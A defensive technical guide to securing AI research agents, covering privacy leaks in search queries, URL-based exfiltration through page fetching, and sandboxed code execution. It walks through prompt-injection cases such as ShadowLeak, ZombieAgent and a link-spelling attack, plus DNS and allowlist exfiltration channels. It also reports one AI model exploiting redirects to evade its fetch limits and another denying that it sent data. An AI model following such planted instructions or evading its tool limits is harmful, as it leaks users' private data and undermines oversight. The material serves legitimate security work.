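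The six models tested differed widely in how often they leaked information and in how they responded to a privacy prompt. In this prompt, they were warned that outsiders might see their web queries and asked not to reveal company information in them.

| Model | Chains solved | Chains solved with privacy prompt | Privacy leakage | Privacy leakage with privacy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 48.7% | 44.5% | 34.0% | 25.5% |
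| Qwen3-8B | 48.4% | 50.1% | 33.4% | 27.2% |
| StepFun-3.5-Flash | 51.4% | 51.6% | 39.6% | 39.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52.4% | 58.3% | 42.9% | 34.8% |
| Chroma Context-1 | 15.2% | 25.6% | 19.1% | 17.9% |
| Gemma4-31B-IT | 63.6% | 60.8% | 9.7% | 1.9% |

The prompt nearly eliminated leakage in Gemma4-31B-IT and made no difference to StepFun-3.5-Flash. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct, it seems to have worked mainly by reducing web searches from 3.8 to 3.2 per chain, rather than by making their wording more careful. Gemma4-31B-IT solved the most chains and leaked the least even without the prompt, so good research evidently doesn't require leaky queries. The six models tested included none of the leading commercial ones, which may well do better.

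No page in these tests contained planted instructions. A model that resisted every prompt injection could still leak at these rates, so the low attack success rates that vendors report don't measure this kind of leak.

The measured rates probably overstate leakage in ordinary work. Gurung and colleagues chose questions likely to lead an agent to put private details in its queries, and their observer sees every query from a single task. A real search provider may see only some of the queries, or see them mixed with those from other tasks. But a better observer finds more leakage. When Claude Opus 4.7 replaced StepFun-3.5-Flash as observer and judge on 100 chains, measured leakage for Qwen3-4B-Instruct rose from 38.3% to 52.0%, and intent leakage rose from 51.3% to 96.3%.

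### Training for success and training for privacy

Training an agent only to succeed at research makes it leak more private information. Gurung and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with reinforcement learning that rewarded it for finding and choosing the right documents. The share of chains it solved rose from 48.7% to 59.3%, but privacy leakage rose from 34.0% to 51.8%. The model also went from 3.8 to 7.4 web searches per chain. The extra searches probably explain part of the improvement, but they also gave the observer more queries to analyze.

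A second version of the training added a penalty for leaks. A small classifier estimated the probability P that a set of queries would reveal something private. Let w be the latest batch of queries and W the recent queries including that batch. The training computed two costs:

direct cost = max(0, P(w) − 0.5)

mosaic cost = max(0, P(W) − max(P(W without w), 0.5))

The penalty was the larger of the direct cost and the mosaic cost. The direct cost applies to a batch that is revealing by itself, and the mosaic cost to one that becomes revealing when combined with earlier queries. Suppose the classifier gives the first two Lee's Market queries a probability of 0.2, the third query alone 0.1, and all three together 0.9. The third query then has a direct cost of zero but a mosaic cost of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.

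With this penalty, the model solved 58.1% of chains and leaked in 6.5% of runs. Training with the direct cost alone, without the mosaic term, raised leakage to 15.1%. The method also reduced leakage in two other small models, compared with training for success alone.

The privacy-trained model still searched the web more often than the original, 5.1 times per chain, but it named the company in 16.8% of its queries, compared with 42.9% before training. It included a percentage in 5.3% of them, compared with 17.3%. It also searched the internal documents more often. In one chain about a healthcare company's move to cloud computing, the original model searched the web for the company's own migration announcement, while the privacy-trained model searched for migration trends in healthcare technology. In many of the queries that leaked information, the original model was apparently looking on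 the public web for facts that only the internal documents contained, which would explain why the trained model could drop those queries and lose so little.

The training was much less successful at hiding what the agent was researching. Claude Opus 4.7 could still work out the research questions in 75.7% of the privacy-trained model's runs. For a company planning an acquisition, the question may be the most sensitive information. Most developers can't retrain the commercial models they use, so they have to put limits in the harness.

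### Limits on search and their cost

The easiest option is to limit query length. Promptwatch's *Inside ChatGPT's Search Engine*, an analysis of about 10,500 queries, found an average length of 48 characters and a maximum of 117. A 120-character limit would have blocked none of them, but it would stop an agent from sending a long customer record in one search. OpenAI recommends checking tool arguments against fixed patterns, which could catch email addresses or encoded data.

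Neither check does much to prevent small leaks. One 95-character query in *MosaicLeaks* revealed a company's name, its cloud migration and an internal figure of 70%. An attacker could also have the agent split a longer text across several searches in ordinary words. Tighter limits would catch more of these leaks but would also block legitimate searches for part numbers or exact phrases.

Removing private details from queries can greatly reduce leakage with little effect on the agent's success rate. Gurung and colleagues tried a filter that deleted the company's name and any named entities the agent had seen in internal documents, including people, organisations and, in the software they used, dates and percentages. The filter cut Qwen3-4B-Instruct's leakage from 34.0% to 11.6% and left its success rate essentially unchanged. A stricter filter that deleted every named entity cut leakage to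 3.8%, but the model then solved 42.5% of chains instead of 48.7%. When combined with privacy training, the milder filter cut leakage to 2.0%, and the model solved 57.5% of chains.

The supplier assistant would need an exception, because the suppliers' names appear in the purchase records and the milder filter would delete them from its queries. The harness could allow names that the manager typed and remove everything else from the order lookup. Prices and delivery figures would then stay inside the company, unless the model rounded or reworded them.

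A filter model can recognise rewording that fixed rules miss. OpenAI suggests having a second language model read each tool call and decide whether to block it, but its sample instructions show that model only one call at a time. The filter would probably approve all three Lee's Market queries, because it would need to see the earlier queries to catch them.

Even then, a small filter makes many mistakes. The classifier that Gurung and colleagues trained read whole lists of queries together with the private facts at stake. It caught 76.3% of the leaking lists, and 62.5% of the lists it flagged did leak. Given the mix of leaking and harmless lists in the test, it must also have flagged about 19% of the harmless ones. Before training, the same model flagged nearly everything. An agent behind such a filter would lose many legitimate searches. A larger model would presumably do better, but it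 would add cost and delay to every search, and an attacker could try to mislead it too.

Caps on the number of searches are easy to set. OpenAI's interface has a limit on total tool calls, mainly to control cost and delay. Fewer queries give an observer less to combine, and a cap limits how much an attacker can extract in pieces. But a single query can leak a secret, and the privacy-trained model leaked far less than the original while searching more. Luo and colleagues note that a research session can involve tens or hundreds of retrieval rounds. A cap low enough to protect privacy would therefore probably make the research much worse. A generous cap is still useful for stopping runaway or hijacked sessions.

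Searching a stored copy of the web changes who receives the query. OpenAI's *Web search* describes a cached mode for developers that searches saved pages without accessing the live internet. ChatGPT has a similar option, which is also part of an optional security setting called Lockdown Mode. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), browsing in this setting sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. OpenAI still receives the queries. A company that runs its own index can keep its queries entirely in-house, but it has to collect the pages and keep them up to date.

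The main drawback is poorer coverage. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* warns that pages may be missing or out of date, especially on niche sites, and that results may not show when a page was saved. This would hurt the supplier comparison, since small bolt manufacturers have niche sites and news of financial trouble is useful only if it is recent. Cached pages can still contain planted instructions. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, that setting turns off deep research completely, so users who choose it lose the research agent.

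The strictest option is to withhold web search whenever private data is in the context. Microsoft lets administrators turn off web search in Copilot's Work mode while leaving it on in Web mode. Withholding search prevents both deliberate theft and accidental leaks of that data through queries, and nobody has to judge whether each query is safe. It is a crude form of information-flow control, which tracks where data came from and restricts where it can go. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) found that, of the governance mechanisms it surveyed, only information-flow control covers both leakage by combination and leakage through inferences across sessions.

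Like splitting the work into two runs, this rule prevents private findings from guiding public research. In 709 of the 790 mixed chains in *MosaicLeaks*, at least one public question comes after a private one, so an agent under this rule could not complete them in a single run. Those chains were designed to depend on such steps, and ordinary tasks would suffer less. The supplier assistant could finish its web research first and lose access to search at the first order lookup. Its queries would still show the search provider which suppliers the company is considering. Of all these options, only an index that the company runs itself would hide that.

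## Page fetching: who chooses the address

Page fetching is a more direct way to steal data than web search, because anyone can set up a site and receive the page requests sent to it, while an attacker rarely controls the search company that receives a query. How much an attacker can take depends mainly on who may choose the address: the user, a search engine, the author of a web page or the model itself.

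### How an address carries data

A web address identifies a site by its domain and usually a page on that site. It may also include values such as a search term or a page number. To open the page, the fetch tool sends the address to the site's server. The site's owner can set the server to accept any text after the domain, return an ordinary page and keep the text. Websites commonly log the addresses that visitors request, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains, so collecting the text takes no special software.

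Suppose text on a bolt supplier's page gets the supplier assistant to request an address on that supplier's site that ends with a rival's price. The request sends the price to the supplier even if no page exists at that address, and the manager may never notice. Images and links in the finished report can leak data in the same way.

The simplest fetch tool downloads one document per call and doesn't load images or run scripts, so the harness can check every request. A browser may send dozens of requests for a single page. But the simple tool can't read pages that a script assembles in the visitor's browser, a limitation that Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* listed in June 2026.

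The harness should check the address before sending any part of it, even in the lookup that translates the domain into a numerical address. An attacker who owns a domain can receive lookups for every name under it, and those names can contain stolen text too.

### When the tool accepts any address

Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, tested an agent whose only protection was the model's own judgement. The agent could retrieve text from websites and query a company knowledge base that held a secret about a fictional Project Alpha. A user asked it to summarise a blog post. The post reproduced part of a Wikipedia article and contained planted instructions, in white text on a white background, to look up the secret, insert it into an address on the researchers' server and request that address.

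Rall and colleagues tried 89 templates for the planted instructions, each in its original form and in eleven variations, such as rewording, translation into Hindi, encoding and invisible characters. That gave 1,068 attempts per model. Grok 4 leaked the secret in 72.4% of them, Mercury in 29.1% and the largest Qwen3 model in 28.3%. Six of the 28 models never leaked it, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 nano.

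Model size didn't explain the differences. Llama 4 Maverick and Hermes 4 both have about 400 billion parameters, but the first leaked in 10.1% of attempts and the second in 0.1%. Rall and colleagues credit the good results of OpenAI's models to training that teaches them to rank a developer's or user's instructions above text from tools. Disguising the attacker's instructions made them less effective, because the models had more trouble following them. The disguises would matter more against a filter that scans pages for suspicious text.

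All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have superseded them, so the percentages are not estimates for current agents. The zeros also don't prove that the six models were safe, because every model faced the same standard attacks, once each, whereas a real attacker can retry and adapt the wording to one model.

That kind of adaptation worked against a commercial research agent. In *ShadowLeak*, the security company Radware describes a flaw it found in 2025 in ChatGPT's deep research agent, which affected users who had connected the agent to Gmail. The attacker sent the user an email with hidden instructions. When the user later asked for research on the day's emails, the agent read the planted one, found an employee's name and home address in another message, and sent both to the attacker's server as part of a web address, without the user clicking on anything.

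Radware's early versions of the attack failed because the agent recognised the request as malicious. The company revised the wording over several rounds until the attack succeeded every time in its tests. In the final version, the model encoded the personal details before requesting the page, so the layer that handled the request received only a meaningless string. A filter that searches outgoing addresses for names would miss the encoded details.

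The attack was possible because the agent's browsing tool could open any address. OpenAI already restricted which sites could supply images for ChatGPT's answers, but Radware found no comparable limit on the pages the agent opened. The request was sent from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer couldn't have seen it on its own network. Radware reported the flaw on June 18, 2025, and OpenAI fixed it by early August.

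Radware recommends monitoring whether an agent's actions still match what the user wanted. That could catch many kinds of attack, but it requires judging intent. A rule about addresses is narrower and much easier to enforce.

### Rules for choosing addresses

There are three main alternatives to accepting any address. All of them let the harness decide without judging whether the model has been manipulated.

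| Addresses the tool accepts | What the rule blocks | What can still leak data | Research it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any address | Nothing | Any text that fits in an address | None |
| Addresses on an allowlist of domains | Requests to the attacker's own site | Permitted sites that forward requests or host the attacker's account | Reading sites that nobody listed |
| Addresses already seen in the conversation | Addresses that the model composes | The model's choice among links that an attacker wrote | Guessing an address or changing a page number in one |
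| Addresses in a public index | Addresses made up for one user | The model's choice among indexed pages | Reading new, unlisted or personalised pages |

**An allowlist of domains** suits tasks with a known set of sources. The supplier assistant might have access to a company registry, a product safety regulator and a few news sites. The model can write any address within those domains, for instance by putting a company number into a registry address. Willison (2025) considers this much stronger protection than checking whether an address has appeared before, provided the developer chooses the domains strictly.

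Choosing which sites to permit is difficult because even a respectable site may let an attacker collect data. In one case that Willison (2026) describes, the list of permitted sites for Anthropic's Claude Cowork included Anthropic's own developer service, and planted instructions could upload the user's files there to the attacker's account. Anthropic also treats permission for a domain as permission for all of its subdomains, so a developer who permits a hosting service may also permit every customer's site on it. Developers can narrow Anthropic's filters to a path within a site.

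OpenAI rejected a list of trusted sites as a complete solution for ChatGPT, partly because strict rules would produce frequent warnings that people learn to click through. This objection is strong for a general assistant whose users read all over the web, but weaker for an agent that checks the same few registries every day. The supplier assistant falls in between, since a fixed list would exclude the small manufacturers that the manager most needs to learn about.

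Anthropic's fetch tool **accepts only addresses that have already appeared** in the user's messages, in earlier search or fetch results, or in the results of tools that the developer's own program runs. It refuses addresses that appear only in the model's own output. This blocks ShadowLeak's method, in which the model built a new address around the stolen data. The rule limits research only modestly, because an agent that also has web search can usually find a page's exact address by searching.

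The exception for the developer's own tools can undo the protection. A tool that runs code returns whatever the code prints, including an address that the model wrote into the code. In the supplier assistant, the sandbox for calculations could therefore turn a forbidden address into a permitted one. Anthropic's *Web fetch 工具*, a newer Chinese edition of the documentation, describes this problem and a setting, `url_sources`, that excludes the results of chosen tools. By default, the fetch tool accepts addresses from all of the developer's tools.

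In January 2026, OpenAI described **checking addresses against a public index**. A separate program crawls the public web without access to anyone's conversations and records the addresses it finds. ChatGPT can automatically open an address that exactly matches one in the index. Otherwise, the system tells the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning. OpenAI reasons that an address that existed before the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's private data.

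An index check suits a company with its own crawler. It would block some legitimate research, such as opening a press release published an hour ago or a registry page generated for one search. The user can approve such pages individually, but someone must then be present during a long research run. OpenAI also says that the check only concerns data leaving through the address. A page in the index can still contain false claims or planted instructions.

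A rule helps only if every part of the product applies it. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* notes that OpenAI's earlier address check, introduced in December 2023, was missing from the ChatGPT apps for macOS and iOS. Similarly, the agent in ShadowLeak had limits on images but not on pages. Putting the check inside the only component that can make web requests is safer than relying on each development team to remember it.

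### Spelling out secrets through links

A model that can't write an address can still leak information through which existing addresses it opens. *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, a news report from January 2026, describes how ZombieAgent, a successor to ShadowLeak, used this to get around stricter rules. The planted instructions supplied a ready-made address for each letter and digit, and the agent spelled out the stolen data by opening those addresses in order. OpenAI responded by barring ChatGPT from opening links from emails, with exceptions such as links in a well-known public index.

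The same idea worked against Anthropic's rule in July 2026. In *The Memory Heist*, the developer Ayush Paul (2026) examined the ordinary Claude chat app, which keeps a summary of what it has learned about the user and can search past conversations. When Paul asked Claude to put a name into an address on his own site, the fetch tool blocked the request. But it allowed Claude to open links on pages it had already fetched, and Paul controlled the links on his pages.

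Paul's home page linked to one page for each letter of the alphabet. Each of those pages linked to 27 more, which added another letter or a hyphen to the text so far. The server created further pages as Claude requested them, so Claude could spell any name by following links, without composing an address. Paul's server logged ten such requests, each one character longer than the one before, ending with his full name.

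Those early tests used open requests from Paul himself. For the attack, he disguised the site as a coffee shop with a security check that supposedly required AI assistants to identify their users. Claude gave away Paul's name, home city and employer, and the conversation showed no sign of a leak. The site displayed the false check only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude (Willison, 2026), so a person inspecting the page would have seen nothing unusual.

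Anthropic fixed the vulnerability in the chat app by stopping the fetch tool from opening links in pages it had fetched. According to Willison, Anthropic paid Paul no bounty and told him it had already found the problem internally.

The developer documentation doesn't match that repair. In June 2026, before Paul's report, the documentation for Anthropic's API, the interface through which developers use its models, listed addresses from earlier fetch results as permitted. In November, the newer edition still listed them as permitted by default. Developers can now use `url_sources` to exclude fetch results while keeping search results, which comes close to the repaired chat app. A developer who assumes the repair applies everywhere could build an agent with the original weakness.

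Research often consists of following links, which is a reason to leave them available. Under the stricter setting, the supplier assistant couldn't click from a manufacturer's home page to its certificates, or from a news story to the court filing it cites. It would have to search for those pages, and would find them only if the search engine lists them.

As a compromise, the harness could record which page supplied each link and allow the agent to follow links from a regulator or an established newspaper but not from unknown sites. Allowing only links within the same site would not help, because all of Paul's links led to other pages on his own site.

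Search results also leave a small opening. An attacker could get a set of pages into a search engine, one for each letter, and have the agent search for and open the right ones. That would be slower and less reliable than Paul's method, since the attacker doesn't control which results the search engine returns.

### Bits per fetch and the effect of a cap

How much such a channel can leak is easy to calculate. If a page has N links and the agent opens one, the server learns which of N possibilities the agent chose:

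bits per fetch = log₂ N

A fetch carries about 4.7 bits when the page has 26 links, one for each letter. Ten fetches carry 47 bits, enough to identify any one of the roughly 141 trillion ten-letter strings. Paul's pages had 27 links, so each fetch carried about 4.75 bits. His name has ten characters, including the hyphen.

An address that the model composes can carry far more data. Anthropic's tool refuses addresses longer than 250 characters. If the protocol and domain take up 30 of those, 220 remain for data. If each of these can be any of 64 characters, it carries 6 bits, so a single request can carry 1,320 bits. Sending as much through Paul's links would take about 278 fetches.

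The table below shows the most an attacker could extract under different caps. It leaves out the extra fetch that opens the attacker's first page. The middle column assumes a page with 676 links, one for every pair of letters.

| Fetches allowed | Choosing among 26 links | Choosing among 676 links | Composing 250-character addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 bits (1 letter) | 9.4 bits (2 letters) | 1,320 bits (220 characters) |
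| 5 | 23.5 bits (5 letters) | 47 bits (10 letters) | 6,600 bits (1,100 characters) |
| 10 | 47 bits (10 letters) | 94 bits (20 letters) | 13,200 bits (2,200 characters) |
| 50 | 235 bits (50 letters) | 470 bits (100 letters) | 66,000 bits (11,000 characters) |

A cap on the number of fetches does little when the model can compose URLs, because one request can hold a customer's name, address and order history. The cap becomes useful once the tool restricts the model to existing links. An attacker can still extract more data per fetch by adding links to each page, but doubling the bits per fetch requires squaring the number of links.

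Some secrets are very short, however. A bolt price below $100, to the nearest cent, has 10,000 possible values, so three fetches, each choosing among 26 links, are enough to reveal it (they can distinguish 17,576 values). Whether the company plans to drop a supplier is a yes-or-no question, so one fetch that chooses between two links can reveal the answer. Comparing three suppliers properly might require reading twenty or thirty pages, so a cap high enough to permit the research would protect long documents but not these facts.

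A cap on pages per site fits this problem better than a cap on the total. The assistant may need thirty pages in all but rarely more than five from an unvetted site. An attacker with several sites could get around the per-site cap, but the attack would have to be more elaborate, which would give the model more chances to detect something odd. The harness could also flag a run of nearly identical addresses on one site, which ordinary research seldom produces.

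Developers have to set these limits themselves. Anthropic's tool has no default cap. Its optional `max_uses` setting counts fetches within a single turn of the conversation, so the count restarts with each follow-up question.

Embrace The Red also suggests stopping the agent from requesting the same full address twice in one session, or answering the second request from a stored copy. This addresses a weakness that remains under OpenAI's index rule. A large website probably already has 36 indexed pages, and an attacker can assign one to each letter and digit. If the agent can open each page only once, it can't spell a word with a repeated letter.

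The ban wouldn't have stopped Paul, whose addresses never repeated, but the index rule would have, because nobody could get trillions of generated pages indexed in advance. The two limits work well together but don't close the channel completely. With a separate indexed page for each letter in each position, 260 pages could spell any ten-letter word without a repeat visit. An attacker could also assign pages to whole words or likely answers, so counting letters can understate the leak.

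Anthropic's June documentation acknowledged that some risk remained even with all its restrictions. It advised developers to use the fetch tool only in trusted environments or with non-sensitive data, and to consider disabling it where leaks are a concern. For the supplier assistant, the equivalent would be to remove page fetching, along with web search, as soon as it first looks up an order. A designer who needs web access and order lookups at the same time should assume that a few short facts can leak.

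### Faults in the address check

A good rule can fail because the code that applies it checks addresses incorrectly. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had a list of trusted domains that its fetch tool could contact without asking the user. According to the security company Mondoo, versions before 1.0.111 checked only whether the requested domain began with a trusted name. This flaw is listed as CVE-2026-24052.

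The check matched only the beginning of the domain name. Ownership of a domain depends on its last parts, and the owner can put almost anything in front of them. An attacker could therefore own a longer name that began with a trusted one, and Claude Code would contact that site without the user's consent.

The address check should extract the domain with a standard address parser and accept it only if it equals a listed domain or ends with a dot followed by that domain. Matching the ending without the dot is unsafe because an attacker can register a new name that ends in the same letters. The tool that sends the request should use the same parser, since two parsers can place the end of the domain differently in an unusual address.

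Two domains with different owners can also look identical on screen, because some characters look alike, such as the Cyrillic "а" and the Latin "a". The danger is greatest when a person copies a domain into an allowlist or approves one by eye. Software that compares the characters exactly will detect the difference. Anthropic recommends using plain ASCII names in domain lists where possible.

Redirects defeat a check that covers only the first address. Many legitimate sites forward visitors elsewhere, so a request that begins on a trusted domain can end on an attacker's server with the data still attached. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude itself exploited redirects, using link-shortening services to get around limits in its fetch tool. The harness should turn off automatic redirects and apply the full address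 rule to each new destination before contacting it. Some legitimate pages will fail this check, for instance when a company has moved to a new domain, and the agent can list them for the user.

The last common fault is letting the agent fetch private data from internal addresses. A fetch tool often runs on a server inside a company's network, where it can reach administrative pages and internal services that outsiders can't. Some cloud systems also give programs on the server access credentials through a special internal address. If a planted instruction makes the agent request such an address, the internal service may respond because the request comes from inside the network. Like Hardy's compiler, the fetch tool then uses its own authority for someone else's purpose.

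Anthropic's hosted tool refuses private addresses, and developers who write their own fetch tool need to do the same. Checking the domain name is not enough, because the owner of an ordinary-looking domain can point it at an internal IP address. The tool should look up the IP address, reject it if it is in a private or otherwise reserved range, and then connect to that same address without a second lookup, since the domain's owner could change the result in between. Running the tool on a separate network with no route to internal services also protects the company if the check has a bug.

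## Code execution without network access or credentials

Limits on web search and page fetching work only if every request goes through the harness. A program that the model writes can bypass them if it has network access, because it can contact websites directly. Code execution is still useful enough that many research agents should have it, but the code should run in a sandbox without network access or credentials.

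### What code adds to research

Models make mistakes in long calculations, and code avoids most of them. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) gives two examples of questions that call for Python: what percentage of gold medals at the 2012 Olympics went to Sweden, and how much rain fell on average in California, Washington and Oregon in July 2023. According to Anthropic's *Code execution tool*, Claude runs code for multi-step calculations, data analysis, charts, simulations and reading files such as spreadsheets, but answers simple arithmetic directly.

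The supplier assistant needs code for similar reasons. To find out how often a supplier delivered late, it has to compare two dates for every order. A model reading through 2,000 orders will probably miscount the late ones, but a short program can count them exactly, and someone can check its method afterwards.

Code can also shorten web pages before the model reads them. Most pages contain menus, scripts and other text that takes up context but is irrelevant to the question. In what Anthropic calls dynamic filtering, Claude writes a program that extracts the relevant parts of search results and pages, so only those parts enter the context. Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* (2026) compares two models with and without filtering on two benchmarks. Each BrowseComp question has one answer, a fact that is deliberately hard to find. DeepsearchQA questions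 require complete lists of answers and are scored by F1, which falls if the model gives wrong answers or misses right ones.

| Model | BrowseComp, unfiltered | BrowseComp, filtered | DeepsearchQA, unfiltered | DeepsearchQA, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 46.6% | 52.6% | 59.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.3% | 61.6% | 69.8% | 77.3% |

The average gain was 11 percentage points, with 24% fewer input tokens. Filtering didn't always save money, because the model has to write the filtering programs. Price-weighted token use fell for Sonnet 4.6 but rose for Opus 4.6. Anthropic has since released newer models, and their results may differ.

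Filtering also reduces how much untrusted text the model reads, but this is a weak defence because an attacker can put instructions in the paragraph the program is most likely to keep.

### Why code is the broadest tool

A search call contains a query and a fetch call contains an address, and the harness can check both. A code call contains a whole program, and the harness can't reliably tell from the text what the program will do. For example, a program can assemble an address from fragments while it runs. The dependable way to limit it is to limit its environment. If that environment has a network connection, credentials or shared files, a program can do the work of tools that the designer left out:

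| Tool left out | What a program needs to do the same work |
|---|---|
| Fetching any web address | A network connection |
| Sending email | A network connection and the password to a mail account |
| Free SQL queries | A connection to the database and a password for it |
| Creating purchase orders | A connection to the ordering system and an employee's credentials |
| Searching the shared drive | A folder that the sandbox shares with the drive |
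| Writing files | A shared folder with permission to write |

A supplier assistant with four tools on its list could therefore have most of the ten candidates in practice.

Asking a person to approve each program is a poor substitute for limiting the environment. Claude Code originally asked its users before it changed files, ran commands or used the network. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved about 93% of these requests and paid less attention as they saw more of them. A sandbox that blocks the network by default reduced the number of requests by 84%. Most of those users were programmers and could at least read the commands, which a purchasing manager usually can't do.

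### An agent with only a shell

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested agents whose only tool was a shell, which runs any command the model writes. The agents had to read a total of 100 Wikipedia pages and summarise each in two or three sentences. The same machine held a file of secrets, and each page contained hidden instructions to find the file and upload it to an outside server. The user's prompt included a warning not to execute malicious commands embedded in the page.

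The tested models, all from OpenAI, obeyed a plain request to upload a file on 0–2% of pages, except for gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, which obeyed on 26%. When Ye and colleagues added a paragraph that imitated the model's own reasoning to argue that the upload was allowed, the rate rose to 56–70%, depending on the model. These figures include attempted uploads that failed.

Ye and colleagues attribute the increase to role confusion. Markers label the text that came from a tool, but the model judges who wrote a passage largely by how it sounds. In a related test, users made harmful requests directly and added forged reasoning to justify them. When another model reworded the reasoning to remove its characteristic style but kept the argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

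OpenAI has replaced these models, and Ye and colleagues expect further safety training to make models better at detecting this trick. The experiment is still a reason not to rely on tests with familiar attacks, since models that resisted nearly all the plain requests complied with a new kind more than half the time.

The agent's design made these failures damaging because the same tool that downloaded the page and found the secrets could also send them out. With a separate fetch tool and a shell without network access, the models would presumably have tried to upload the file just as often, but the uploads would have failed.

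### Closing the network

Without a network boundary, an injected program can send everything in the sandbox to an attacker at once. It can also download more instructions or contact other services inside the company's network.

Similar products have different defaults for network access, so developers need to check them. Anthropic's hosted code tool has no internet access at all. The hosted containers in OpenAI's *Shell* have none unless an administrator approves specific domains and the developer also requests them. But OpenAI's hosted sandboxes for its Agents API, which is in beta, allow outbound connections unless the developer or a saved template restricts them. A developer who needs these sandboxes only for calculations has to set `network.access` to `disabled`.

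A sandbox that blocks ordinary connections can still leak data if it can look up domain names, because lookups can carry stolen text out, just as they can in page fetching. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes this flaw in the environment where ChatGPT runs Python. In a demonstration, the researchers used lookups to send out a patient's name from an uploaded document, along with ChatGPT's medical assessment. Replies to the lookups could also carry commands into the container.

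ChatGPT gave the user no warning and, when asked, denied sending the data anywhere. According to Check Point Research, the model treated its environment as offline and so didn't identify the lookups as a data transfer. The malicious instructions in these demonstrations came from a prompt the user pasted in or from a customised version of ChatGPT, but any program in the environment could use the channel. OpenAI had already found the problem internally and finished deploying the fix on February 20, 2026.

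*AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (BeyondTrust, 2026) describes a similar flaw in Amazon's cloud service. Amazon had advertised Sandbox mode as providing "complete isolation with no external access". BeyondTrust's researchers planted their instructions in a data file, as an attacker might do with a spreadsheet that a research agent downloads. They reported the flaw in September 2025. Amazon released a fix in November, withdrew it, and decided in December to change the documentation instead. It closed the DNS channel in April 2026, a month after BeyondTrust published its findings.

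Developers can fix this kind of flaw by turning off DNS lookups inside the sandbox or answering them only for approved names. They can test a sandbox by running a lookup inside it for a name under a domain they own and checking whether the request reaches their server.

### Leaks through a permitted destination

Developers sometimes let code reach a few network destinations so that it can install packages or call a service, but an attacker may be able to use those destinations too. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes how planted instructions could make Claude's code tool upload a user's past conversation to an attacker's Anthropic account. *Hackers Turn Claude AI Into Data Thief With New Attack* (Underhill, 2025) reports that the tool's default network setting, "Package managers only", permitted access to domains that included Anthropic's own API.

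The upload flaw in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, had the same cause. The planted instructions supplied the attacker's API key. All outgoing requests passed through a proxy, which allowed the upload because it was going to an approved domain.

Cowork needs the domain to work, so Anthropic kept it and added a proxy inside the virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) where Cowork runs code. The proxy forwards a request to the API only if the request carries that machine's session token, so an upload with the attacker's key now fails. The check has to be inside the machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's.

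Anthropic concludes that an allowlist is better understood as "a capability grant" than as a filter on destinations. Allowing a domain allows everything a program can do there, including sending files to someone else's account. OpenAI similarly advises developers to allow only domains that attackers can't use to receive stolen data. This is hard to do, and one of OpenAI's own sample allowlists includes GitHub, where anyone can open an account. The supplier assistant's calculations don't need any outside service, so its allowlist can stay empty.

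### Files and credentials

Without a file boundary, an injected program could read any document on the machine, alter the records behind the report, or leave a harmful file where another program would run it. The sandbox should therefore contain only the files the calculation needs. For the supplier assistant, the harness can copy the order lookup results into the sandbox as a read-only file and collect finished charts from one output folder. Anthropic's hosted tool similarly confines code to a workspace and returns only the files a program saves in a designated folder.

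Sharing a live folder is riskier. Cowork reduces the danger by offering folders that are read-only, or writable without permission to delete. The harness should follow symbolic links, which are files that point to another location, to their destination before checking whether the path is permitted. Otherwise, a link inside the shared folder could give access to files outside it. If the folder synchronises with a cloud service, a program can also send data out by saving a file there.

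Credentials can end up in a sandbox because developers often store passwords and API keys in environment variables. OpenAI warns that code written by the agent can read these variables. An injected program could then use a stolen key to log in to other services, or print it for the model to repeat elsewhere.

In a February 2026 test, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work. Its setup steps included reading the colleague's cloud credentials and sending them to an outside address, which Claude did in 24 of 25 attempts. Training a model to distrust web pages doesn't help much against this attack, since the instructions came from the legitimate user. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the environment, such as blocking the upload and keeping the credentials out of reach, could have stopped the leak.

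A sandbox can also have more permissions than anyone intended. Amazon's interpreter runs with a role, which is a set of permissions in the customer's cloud account. According to BeyondTrust, the default role in Amazon's starter toolkit could read all the stored files and secrets in that account. Code running in a tool meant for calculations could therefore read confidential files and, while the sandbox allowed DNS lookups, send them out.

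If code has to call a protected service, a separate program can add the credential outside the sandbox. With OpenAI's shell tool, the model and its code see only a placeholder such as `$API_KEY`, and that program inserts the real key into requests to approved destinations. This prevents theft of the key but not its misuse, because an injected program can still make any request the key allows. The supplier assistant avoids this problem because the harness holds the database password and gives the sandbox only the orders.

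### Packages, time and memory

If code can install packages during a task, an injected program can install the attacker's software and might also send data out through the connection to the package site. Even without an attack, the model could install a malicious package by mistake.

Anthropic's hosted tool avoids this by allowing only preinstalled libraries, including common ones for statistics, charts, spreadsheets and PDFs. OpenAI's hosted sandboxes install the packages that the developer lists, in exact versions if specified, before the agent starts. But the agent may discover halfway through a task that it needs an unusual library that isn't installed. Preinstalled packages also carry some risk. BeyondTrust notes that Amazon's interpreter included more than 270, and a compromised one could open a channel to an attacker as soon as a program loaded it.

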